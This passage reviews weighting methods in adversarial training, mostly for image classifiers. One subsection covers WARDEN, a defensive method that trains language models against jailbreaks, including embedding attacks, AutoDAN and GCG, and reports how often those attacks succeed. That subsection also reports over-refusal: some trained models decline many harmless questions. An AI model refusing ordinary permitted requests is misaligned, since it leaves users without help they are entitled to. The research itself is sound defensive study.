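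On SVHN, adding DPLS to AT raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%. This result needs more caution because A³ found adversarial examples for almost half of the images that the model classified correctly under PGD. Softer labels evidently made PGD less effective in this case, and even the improved model was less robust than unmodified TRADES.

DPLS helped less when added to stronger methods. It raised accuracy under A³ by about 0.55 points when added to either AWP or a method that uses extra unlabelled images, and by 1.0 point when added to MART. Combining DPLS with averaging of the network's parameters over training did better, reaching 55.91% with the AT loss.

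### Less weight for extreme attacks

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, gave less weight to the strongest attacks, but they had a different goal. They wanted to raise the share of random changes that a network resists, which they call probabilistic robustness. Their attack mixes gradient steps with random noise, and so samples changes that tend to have a high loss. If ℓ is the loss of an attacked version, its weight is proportional to

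$$w = e^{-c\,\ell}$$

Extreme versions therefore get less weight. In the original derivation, the weights compare several attacked versions of the same image, and $c$ also sets how strongly the attack favours high losses. The weights then exactly cancel the attack's effect, so the gradient is the same as in training on random noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work found that training on random noise gives a network almost no robustness to real attacks.

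The practical version attacks each image only once, so it weights the images in a batch relative to one another, giving easier ones more weight. It also replaces $c$ with a much smaller constant (the suggested value is 0.001). At that value the weights are nearly equal. For example, an image with a loss of 5 gets 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of 0.1.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way resisted 80.62% of random changes at the largest scale tested, compared with 77.03% for AT. But its accuracy fell from 45.80% to 32.53% under PGD and from 44.94% to 30.51% under CW. The same training without the weights gave 32.15% accuracy under PGD, so the loss of robustness comes from the new attack.

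The weights appeared to matter more on CIFAR-100, where they raised a Wide ResNet's resistance to random changes from 63.98% to 67.12%. If the constant was close to 0.001, differences between training runs are a more plausible cause of this gain than the weights. Adding the weights to FGSM training raised another network's accuracy under PGD from 0.00% to 42.63%, but that run seems to have escaped catastrophic overfitting by chance. The method is therefore little help in deciding how much weight hard images should get.

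### What counts as hard

Much of the conflict between Yu and colleagues and the other groups comes from different definitions of "hard". Liu and colleagues averaged the loss over all of training, while Yu and colleagues used the current loss. Suppose an image has a loss of 3 for 100 epochs and 0.5 for the next 20, after the network memorises it. Liu and colleagues would count it as hard because its average loss is 2.6, but Yu and colleagues would count it as a small-loss image because its current loss is 0.5.

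Yu and colleagues' split supports this reading. Most of the overfitting came from images whose losses became small after epoch 100, and these are probably many of the same images that Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues saw the network fit late. Ranking the late-fitted images by their average loss would settle the matter. Removing small-loss images also prevents the network from memorising any image, because an image's loss must become small before the network can memorise it. The experiment therefore suggests that memorisation contributes to overfitting, but it doesn't show that easy images in particular are responsible.

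It is harder to explain why removing large-loss images didn't stop the overfitting. Timing alone can't be the reason, because Lee and colleagues also removed hard images late, at around epoch 90 to 100, and gained robustness. But accuracy could still have fallen late in training despite their gain of one or two points. Removing the images with the largest losses may also leave many moderately hard ones for the network to memorise. Co-teaching, which filters images throughout training, prevented most of the fall in accuracy in Dong and colleagues' experiments, but it also changed the training in other ways.

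Distance from the boundary gives yet another ordering. GAIRAT's largest weights go to images that the network misclassifies even without an attack, so they include the images that Lee and colleagues found harmful. A weight that peaked at the boundary would favour a different set. The weights of Liu and colleagues come close to doing this, although they presented them as the opposite of GAIRAT's. The table shows each image's influence, measured by the gradient with respect to the true class's score:

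| Probability of true class under attack | Equal weights | Weights of Liu and colleagues | MLCAT loss scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.49 |

With these weights, an image has the most influence when its probability is 0.5, and less as the probability moves away from 0.5 in either direction. Ambiguous images therefore count most, much as proponents of boundary-based weighting recommend, and the method still improved accuracy under AutoAttack.

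Mislabelled images explain only part of the harm. Lee and colleagues trained networks on just the 10,000 hardest images, without attacks, and got 77.60% natural accuracy, close to the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. That would be very unlikely if a large share of the hard images had wrong labels. Adversarial training on the same hard images gave 8.68% robust accuracy, below the 10% expected from guessing, while the easy images gave 39.56%. Most hard images are evidently useful for ordinary training, and become harmful when the network has to classify every attacked version with high confidence.

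### Smaller weights or softer labels

If the labels are too confident, softening them should work better than giving the images less weight. It did in all three direct comparisons. Softer targets beat smaller weights by 5.0 points under AutoAttack in Liu and colleagues' fast training. Temporal ensembling beat co-teaching's filtering by 1.0 point, and DPLS beat pruning by 1.5 points with AT on CIFAR-10.

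The gradients suggest why. If an image has weight $w$ and its true class has probability $p$ under attack, the push towards a higher $p$ is $w(1-p)$. A small weight slows memorisation, but the push disappears only when $p$ reaches 1. If a softened label gives the true class probability $q$ instead, the push is $q - p$, which is zero at $p = q$ and reverses above it. For a hard image with $q = 0.7$, training stops raising $p$ at 0.7, whereas an image with a weight of 0.3 and a one-hot label still gets a push of 0.09 at $p = 0.7$.

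This may also help explain why boundary-based weights work better with TRADES than with AT. MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES increase the penalty for departing from the network's own prediction on the clean image. If the network gives a hard image's true class a probability of only 60% without an attack, a larger weight pushes the network to keep that 60% under attack, whereas in AT the same weight would push it towards 100%.

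## 2022 to 2026: learned weights, worst-case weights and weights for classes

GAIRAT, MAIL and LRAT compute weights from hand-written formulas tuned by trial. From 2022, several groups obtained the weights by optimisation instead. One approach learns a weighting function from validation data, and another trains the model against the worst-case weighting. Related work sets weights or radii for whole classes, because a model with good average robustness can still fail against most attacks on a particular class.

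### Weights learned from validation data

Holtz, Weng and Mishne (2022), in *Learning Sample Reweighting for Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a small second network to choose the weights. MAIL looks only at the gap between the true class and its closest competitor. Their method, BiLAW, gives the weighting network the gap to every class $j$:

$$\Delta_j = p_y(x) - p_j(x)$$

If a network gives a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "ship", subtracting each from 0.5 gives the three values 0, 0.2 and 0.3. Holtz and colleagues had found that attacks often push an image into a class other than the one the network ranked second on the clean image, especially when the network is robust.

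The weighting network has one hidden layer of 128 units. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Attack a batch of training images and take a provisional step with the classifier, using the current weights.
2. Measure the provisional classifier's loss on attacked validation images, and adjust the weighting network to lower it.
3. Go back to the original classifier, recompute the weights and take the real step.

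The second step is possible because the provisional parameters $\theta'$ depend on the weights. With a learning rate of β, $\theta' = \theta - \beta \sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\theta)$, so

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta')}{\partial w_j} = -\beta \, \big\langle \nabla L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta'), \, \nabla \ell_j(\theta) \big\rangle$$

Raising an image's weight lowers the validation loss if the image's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the validation gradient. Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 0). An image with gradient (2, 1) has a dot product of 2 with it and should gain weight, while an image with gradient (−1, 3) has a dot product of −1 and should lose weight.

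The table gives results for a WRN-32-10 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031 (all figures in %):

| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 85.9 | 52.0 | 48.0 |
| GAIRAT | 84.7 | 56.8 | 43.4 |
| Weights set directly by gradient agreement | 86.6 | 52.8 | 42.9 |
| BiLAW | 87.4 | 57.2 | 51.4 |
| TRADES | 83.1 | 53.9 | 52.1 |
| BiLAW with TRADES | 87.1 | 57.4 | 53.6 |

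BiLAW gains 3.4 points over AT under AutoAttack and also raises natural accuracy, by far more than any of the hand-made formulas did. But Holtz and colleagues ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, so each figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and the 1.5-point gain over TRADES is weak evidence that BiLAW is better. The baselines also look odd, because a six-layer network trained with TRADES scored 51.7% in the same experiments, almost as much as the Wide ResNet.

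The CIFAR-100 results are more persuasive because they include TRADES at two penalty factors, a control that the studies of MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES lacked. TRADES had 62.4% natural accuracy and 22.2% accuracy under AutoAttack with a factor of 1, and 56.5% and 26.9% with a factor of 6. BiLAW with TRADES reached 62.8% and 27.2%, matching the better TRADES result on each measure. An independent replication with full AutoAttack runs would be valuable.

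Learning the weights does not by itself prevent the failure seen in GAIRAT. The version that sets each weight directly from gradient agreement, without the weighting network, is five points less robust than AT under AutoAttack. The validation loss is computed with PGD, so optimisation can favour weights that make PGD less effective without making the model more robust. The learned weights were also highest for birds, cats and images that people find hard to identify. Lee and colleagues later found similar images harmful to robustness.

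### Deriving worst-case weights

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) needs no validation data. It imagines an opponent who chooses the weights to make the training loss as large as possible, but who pays a price for moving away from equal weights. If the weights of $n$ images add up to 1, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_w \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \ell_i - r \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \log(n w_i)$$

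Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on attacked image $i$. The second sum penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen weights and equal ones, and the temperature $r$ sets the strength of this penalty.

The best weights for the opponent have a simple formula. Adding a multiplier μ for the condition that the weights sum to 1, and setting the derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero, gives

$$\ell_i - r\big(\log(n w_i) + 1\big) - \mu = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i / r}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j / r}}$$

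Putting these weights back into the objective leaves a problem in θ alone:

$$\min_\theta \; r \log\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\ell_i / r}\Big)$$

Take three images with losses of 0.5, 1 and 2. The table rescales their weights to average 1:

| Loss | Probability of true class | Instance weight, $r = 2$ | Instance weight, $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
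| 2 | 0.14 | 1.44 | 2.53 |

The hardest image counts about twice as much as the easiest at the higher temperature $r$, and twenty times as much at the lower one. Lowering the temperature raises the objective from 1.27 to 1.54, compared with an average loss of 1.17 and a maximum of 2. As $r$ grows, the method becomes AT, and as $r$ approaches 0, training uses only the image with the largest loss.

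With cross-entropy, $e^{\ell/r}$ equals $p^{-1/r}$, where $p$ is the true class's probability under attack. At $r = 1$, an image with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets 60 times the weight of one with 0.6. The derivation gives the weights a clear meaning, but it assumes that examples with a high loss should get more weight. A photograph with the wrong label also has a high loss, so it gets a large weight too.

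### Doubly robust training

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, built a method called DONE on this objective. The formula requires the average of $e^{\ell/r}$ over the whole training set, but each update uses only one batch, so DONE keeps a running average $u$ and gives image $i$ a weight of $e^{\ell_i/r}/u$. A batch of easy images can therefore have a small total weight, whereas in GAIRAT every batch has the same total.

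Sow and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges to a point where the gradient of its objective is small, if the attack has a unique best answer for each image and several other conditions hold. The guarantee covers optimisation and says nothing about robustness on new images. The best of the three versions under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 attacks with ordinary gradient steps instead of sign steps. In the table, "weakest classes" means accuracy under PGD-20 on the three most vulnerable of the ten classes (all figures in %):

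| Training | Natural accuracy | PGD-20 | PGD-20, weakest classes | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 82.10 | 49.29 | 28.35 | 45.22 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22 | 54.81 | 37.45 | 41.10 |
| MAIL | 83.47 | 55.12 | 37.30 | 44.08 |
| DONE, gradient steps | 82.91 | 57.65 | 40.13 | 45.58 |
| DONE, sign steps | 81.68 | 58.71 | 40.27 | 44.41 |

DONE beats AT by 8.4 points under PGD-20 and by 11.8 on the weakest classes, but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack, where the version with sign steps falls slightly below AT. AT loses four points between PGD-20 and AutoAttack, while DONE loses 12 to 14, the same pattern that exposed GAIRAT's weakness. The gain on the weakest classes was measured only under PGD, so most of it could also vanish under a stronger attack.

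The method did better on other data sets. A version that uses the Adam optimiser for the attack raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.27% to 49.13% on SVHN and from 32.58% to 34.59% on STL-10, with little change in natural accuracy. On a set of German traffic signs, it matched AT. When Sow and colleagues made five of the CIFAR-10 classes much rarer than the others, DONE raised PGD-20 accuracy on the weakest classes from 6.25% to 17.19%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.55% to 40.06%.

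### Worst-case weights for language models

Adversarial training of language models requires a similar choice of weights. The attacks are jailbreaks, prompts written to draw a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Searching over words is slow, so recent methods attack the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each piece of text. An attacker can follow gradients in the embeddings, as in an image. The model then learns to prefer a safe reply to a harmful one under attack.

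In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) added worst-case weights to three methods for adversarially training language models, all of which originally weighted examples equally. Continuous adversarial training also trains on ordinary requests, so that the model stays useful. CAPO uses no ordinary requests and relies on a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. MixAT combines attacks on embeddings with attacks on words.

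The new method, WARDEN, sets a limit ρ on how far the weights may move from equal ones, measured by KL divergence, and keeps a small price κ as well:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\mathrm{KL}(w) \le \rho} \; \sum_i w_i \ell_i - \kappa \, \mathrm{KL}(w)$$

Adding a multiplier λ for the limit turns the inner problem into the earlier one with a temperature of λ + κ, which gives

$$\min_\theta \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda \rho + (\lambda + \kappa) \log\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_i e^{\ell_i/(\lambda + \kappa)}\Big)$$

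The user chooses ρ, which determines the temperature together with the losses in the batch. For the three losses in the worked example, a ρ of 0.1 gives a temperature of about 1.4 and instance weights of roughly 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6, as long as κ is smaller than that temperature. If every loss doubled, the temperature would double too and the weights would stay the same, whereas at a fixed temperature the weights would become more uneven.

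One version of WARDEN learns λ along with the model, and another solves for it at every step. The table gives the attack success rate, where lower is better, averaged over direct requests, jailbreaks written by people and two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. It also gives the score on 40 harmless questions, which falls when a model refuses them (all figures in %):

| Model and base method | Attack success, equal weights | λ learned | λ solved | Harmless questions, equal weights | λ learned | λ solved |
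|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62 | 19.75 | 12.13 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12 | 38.63 | 20.63 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, continuous | 7.5 | 3.88 | 6.25 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-7B, continuous | 10 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama2-7B, continuous | 10.63 | 7.75 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
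| Llama3-8B, continuous | 6.25 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |

The clearest success is CAPO on Mistral-7B, where WARDEN more than halves the attack success rate and barely affects usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, a similar reduction comes with a drop in the share of harmless questions answered, from 97.5% to 47.5%. A model that refuses half of all ordinary requests will also refuse more of the harmful ones, so that result doesn't show that the model is better at telling them apart. The same applies to the 0% on Llama3-8B. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning moved by less than four points throughout, so these tests can miss excessive refusal.

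With MixAT, WARDEN lowered attack success from 1.25% to 0% on Zephyr-7B and from 3.13% to 1.25% on Llama3-8B. These differences are tiny in absolute terms, because Zhang and colleagues tested only 40 harmful requests. The publicly released version of continuous adversarial training on Llama3-8B had an attack success rate of 1.25%, compared with 6.25% for the version Zhang and colleagues retrained as their baseline. This five-point gap from retraining alone is as large as most of WARDEN's gains over continuous adversarial training.

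The weighting must be neither too weak nor too strong. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, attack success was lowest at a ρ of about 0.1 and rose at higher values, probably because a few examples came to dominate. Fixing λ at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than equal weights, while solving for λ at each step gave 20.6%.

### Weights and radii set by class

Both BiLAW and DONE gave more weight to images from vulnerable classes without using the class itself to set the weights. Other methods target the worst class directly. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) had given a reason to do so when it found that adversarial training raises the error on clean images much more for cats and dogs than for cars and ships, and reduces the error under attack less for cats and dogs. The differences between classes were small in ordinary training.

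The simplest remedy gives hard classes larger weights. Fair robust learning (FRL) fine-tunes a robust model with new class weights and radii. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) uses the Hedge algorithm, which multiplies each class's weight in every round by a factor that grows exponentially with the class's loss. At a rate of 0.1, a class whose loss stays 1.5 higher than another's gains 16% in relative weight after one round and about 4.5-fold after ten. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) criticises most such schemes as heuristic and optimises the class weights together with the model.

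*CFA* (Wei and colleagues, 2023) introduced class-wise calibrated training, which adjusts each class's radius and the strength of its robustness penalty during training, on the reasoning that each class has its own best settings. Hard classes get a smaller radius. Because the worst class's accuracy also swings widely from one epoch to the next, the method averages the model's parameters over training but leaves out epochs in which that accuracy is low.

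FRL does the opposite and enlarges the radius for hard classes. A larger radius pushes the decision boundary away from a class's images and into the regions of neighbouring classes, which should help the class as long as the network can still learn at that radius. If it can't, a smaller radius may work better.

### Comparing class weights with class labels

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with its own, ABSLD, which changes the labels. ABSLD trains a small network to imitate the predictions of a larger robust one, the teacher. It divides the teacher's logits by a temperature, which differs by class, before turning them into probabilities. If the teacher's logits are 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 40% at 5.

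After every epoch, the temperature $\tau_k$ of class $k$ changes according to

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k - \eta \, \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\max_j |R_j - \bar{R}|}$$

where $R_k$ is the small network's loss on the class and $\bar{R}$ is the average over classes. Classes with above-average loss get sharper labels, so training pushes harder on them. The learning rate η starts at 0.1, so early in training the class furthest from the average moves by 0.1 per epoch.

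The table shows average and worst-class accuracy (%) under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. ABSLD builds on the distillation method RSLAD, and Fair-RSLAD adds class weights to RSLAD.

| Training | What varies by class | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | Nothing | 46.44 | 16.8 |
| TRADES | Nothing | 48.17 | 25.9 |
| FRL | Weights and radii | 46.54 | 28.1 |
| WAT | Weights | 45.97 | 29.5 |
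| DAFA | Weights and radii | 48.05 | 29.0 |
| CFA with TRADES | Radii and penalties | 50.37 | 26.7 |
| RSLAD | Nothing | 51.25 | 25.5 |
| Fair-RSLAD | Weights | 50.69 | 25.4 |
| ABSLD | Labels | 50.25 | 31.0 |
| ABSLD with weights | Labels and weights | 49.96 | 31.8 |
| ABSLD with weights and radii | All three | 49.17 | 35.0 |

Switching from AT to TRADES raises worst-class accuracy by nine points, even without any class-specific changes. Methods that build on TRADES should therefore be compared with TRADES. Compared with it, WAT gains 3.6 points in worst-class accuracy and loses 2.2 in average accuracy, while DAFA gains 3.1 with almost no loss in average accuracy. *DAFA* (2024) also reported that its class weights and class radii each help when used alone, and averaged results over 15 saved models because class accuracies are so noisy.

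CFA is a fairness method, but it adds 2.2 points to average robustness and only 0.8 to the worst class, and natural accuracy falls from 81.45% to 78.64%. Much of the average gain may come from CFA's averaging of parameters over training, which is known to improve average robustness. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) reported better worst-class accuracy than CFA and WAT, with less loss of average robustness.

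The three rows that share the RSLAD recipe give the fairest comparison of weights and labels. Class weights lower the average by 0.6 points and leave the worst class unchanged, while class labels lower the average by 1.0 point and raise the worst class by 5.5. Without a teacher, smoothing labels less for hard classes, rather than equally for all classes, raised the worst class from 18.0% to 25.7% and lowered the average by about a point. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a worst-class figure near 30% has a sampling error of about 1.4 points. ABSLD's lead over WAT is about that size, but its gain over RSLAD is much larger.

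The apparent conflict with Lee and colleagues, who improved average robustness by softening the labels of hard images, comes from a difference in aims. Sharper labels for hard classes lower the average slightly and shift the effort to the worst class. A teacher model's labels can combine the two approaches, because the teacher assigns lower confidence to an ambiguous cat than to a clear one.

In the final row, Zhao and colleagues also let the radius grow for hard classes, up to twice its usual value. This raised accuracy on the worst class by another 3.2 points and lowered the average by 0.8, which favours FRL's direction over CFA's if the worst class matters most. On CIFAR-100, they measured the worst tenth of the classes instead. ABSLD raised accuracy on those classes from 3.7% with RSLAD to 5.6%, which still leaves them almost undefended, and average accuracy fell from 26.46% to 25.39%.

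These methods all change training, so, as *GF-Score* (2026) points out, they don't help someone who wants to check a finished model. *GF-Score* measures how much a finished model's robustness differs between classes, without running attacks.

### Rare classes

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, but most real collections have a few common classes and many rare ones. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compensates by attacking rare classes at a larger radius. It analyses a linear classifier for two classes whose images follow bell-shaped distributions, where one class is $K$ times as common as the other. The common class pushes the decision boundary towards the rare one. Attacking the rare class at a larger radius pushes the boundary back, and the extra radius needed grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log K}$.

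Their method, RobustLT, applies this to any number of classes. If $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ and $K_y$ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of class $y$, the radius is

$$\epsilon_y = (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon + \alpha \, \frac{\sqrt{\log K_y}}{\sum_{y'} P(y') \sqrt{\log K_{y'}}} \, \epsilon$$

Suppose one class has 80% of the images and another has 20%. With α = 0.1 and a standard radius of 8/255, the common class gets 7.2/255 and the rare class 11.2/255. The average over all images is still 8/255, which avoids confusing the effect of a schedule with that of a weaker attack, a problem in several earlier experiments. But RobustLT also ramps all the radii up from zero over a set fraction of training, so the average over the whole run is lower than 8/255.

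Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy under PGD-20 on the rarest 80% of classes in a version of CIFAR-100 whose largest class is ten times the size of its smallest. Combined with adversarial training (AT), RobustLT raised it from 13.28% to 16.32%. CFA and DAFA, which were designed for balanced data, reached 15.41% and 15.23%. RobustLT also raised average robust accuracy, and the improvement held under AutoAttack.

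Changing the loss helped more than changing the radius. Without RobustLT, a method that adjusts the logits for class frequency and also uses stronger image augmentation scored 18.79% on the rare classes, 5.5 points above AT. Adding RobustLT raised this to 23.34%, so the two methods seem to complement each other.

### Do weights change the final model?

Research on ordinary training gives reason to doubt that weights matter. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear effect on the share of images classified as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their random start agreed on 78%. However,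 the 82% figure is steadier because it comes from majority votes of nine networks.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Once a network classifies an image correctly by a large logit gap $m$, its cross-entropy is close to $e^{-m}$. Suppose two images on opposite sides of the boundary have weights of 256 and 1. Training roughly balances their weighted losses:

$$256 \, e^{-m_1} = e^{-m_2} \quad \Rightarrow \quad m_1 - m_2 = \log 256 \approx 5.5$$

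If the two gaps add up to 11, they are about 8.3 and 2.7, and the boundary lies three quarters of the way towards the second image. Training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging every logit, which also widens the gaps. When the gaps add up to 1,100, they are about 553 and 547, and the boundary is almost exactly in the middle.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of this effect and extended it to weights that training optimises along with the model. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, covered weights that change during training, including those from DRO. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is training with equal weights.)

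Their argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss. Whatever the weights are, every update adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one set of parameters reachable by such updates fits all the examples exactly, so weighted and unweighted training must both reach it if the training error goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks. They also showed that a penalty on large parameters makes a difference only if it is strong enough to leave a substantial training error. This fits Byrd and Lipton's experiments, where such a penalty restored some of the weights' influence.

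Adversarial training usually falls outside these theorems in several ways. The error on attacked training images is often well above zero, particularly at the best checkpoint, which comes early. When a model can't classify every image correctly, the weights influence which ones it gets wrong. Training also normally includes a penalty on large parameters. Finally, the argument about reachable points assumes fixed inputs, but the attack produces new ones in every epoch.

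In the experiments, weights affect the results, often for the worse. GAIRAT's large deficit under AutoAttack is hard to explain if weights make no difference. However, the theorems don't cover GAIRAT's weights, because they require weights bounded away from zero. Class weights also affect the results, since WAT did better on the worst class but worse elsewhere.

The theory becomes more relevant as networks grow or train for longer, because they then fit more of the attacked images. Moderate weights should then have less effect, and MAIL-TRADES and VIR-TRADES gained less on Wide ResNets than on a ResNet-18, but two networks per method are too few to establish a trend. A direct test would train networks of several sizes with and without the weights, record the error on attacked training images, and check whether the weighted and unweighted models become more alike as that error approaches zero.
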